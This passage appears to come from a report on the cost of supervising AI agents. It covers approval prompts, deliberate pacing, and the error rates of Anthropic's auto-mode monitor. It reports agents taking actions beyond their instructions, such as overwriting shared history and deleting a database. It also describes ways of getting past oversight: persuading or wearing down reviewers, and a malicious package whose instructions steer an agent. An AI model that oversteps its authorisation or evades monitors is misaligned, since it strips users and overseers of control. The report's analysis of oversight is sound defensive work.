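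Approval prompts can also delay the agent for much longer than they occupy the user. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each prompt when they approved everything. At that rate, 100 prompts take 13 minutes of attention, but if the user is busy elsewhere and takes two minutes to notice each one, the agent also sits idle for more than three hours. Approving a plan avoids nearly all of that delay and is the better use of attention when the main risk is that the agent has misunderstood the task. Plan approval would not have caught the estimated ticket price, because that decision arose only once the agent was on the aquarium's website.

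A sensible compromise is to ask a person for confirmation only when a mistake can't be undone. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching oversight to an action's impact, by logging routine browsing and checking it later, and requiring confirmation for irreversible steps. Anthropic's February study estimated that only 0.8% of agent actions on its programming interface were irreversible. If a program could pick those out reliably, a person would face one prompt per 125 actions on average.

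Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development*, propose planning an agent's pauses around the overseer. They define deliberate pacing as adjusting when and how autonomous work proceeds so that people can still understand and influence important decisions. For example, an agent might choose a software library and build several components and tests around it. A developer who objects at the end has to discard much of that work, but may not yet know enough to choose at the outset, so the best time to pause is somewhere in between.

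This November 2026 paper is a proposal and does not test whether such pauses help. It draws on 20 sources about slowing down software development, most of which assume that people write the code themselves. The planned study would compare pauses with continuous monitoring and with review afterwards. The hidden-defect study gives some reason for caution, because its participants had unlimited time for each task and still missed most of the defects. A pause without new information could become one more prompt to click through.

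### Whether machine monitors remove the cost

In auto mode, a model makes most of these approval decisions instead of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. When the model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative. Control returns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

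In an early evaluation, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 real actions that overstepped an agent's instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history. The miss rate was 11% in the later test with 1,053 commands, but those commands were meant to be obvious.

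False alarms still happen, but they bother people less because the agent usually just has to try again. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the early rates would produce about 40 false alarms and eight correct ones in every 10,000 actions. False alarms are still easy to mistake for success. Anthropic cites a customer, Gusto, where about 10% of sessions include a block, as evidence that the reviewer is useful, but a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would by itself produce the same figure in sessions of about 26 actions.

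The automatic reviewer helps less when it refers doubtful actions to a person. In Yan's study, it referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, and users approved 46% of them. Attackers may exploit this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear human reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

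People also have to supervise the monitor, which is hard because dangerous actions are rare. With only 52 examples, a measured miss rate of 17% could reflect a true rate from about 9% to 30%. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of dangerous actions, testers would need it to catch every one of about 300 representative examples. Anthropic therefore also relies on artificial attacks. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found weaknesses, Anthropic strengthened the monitor, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

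This work takes a lot of effort, but a developer can do it once for all users, whereas each user has to respond to approval prompts every day. The total burden on people probably falls. Users still have to tell the monitor which servers and accounts to trust, and deal with the consequences of whatever it misses.

The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for confirmation but wants more independent evidence. Willison (2026) gives the example of a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to download files before running the tests. The download command looks like ordinary setup, and he doubts any version of auto mode could stop it. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

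Anthropic still advises people to review actions themselves when an agent changes important production systems. Its experiment suggests that this review will work only if there are few prompts and they state the consequences clearly. Restricting access requires less of the reviewer. An account without permission to delete databases would have stopped Grigorev's agent whether or not he was paying attention.
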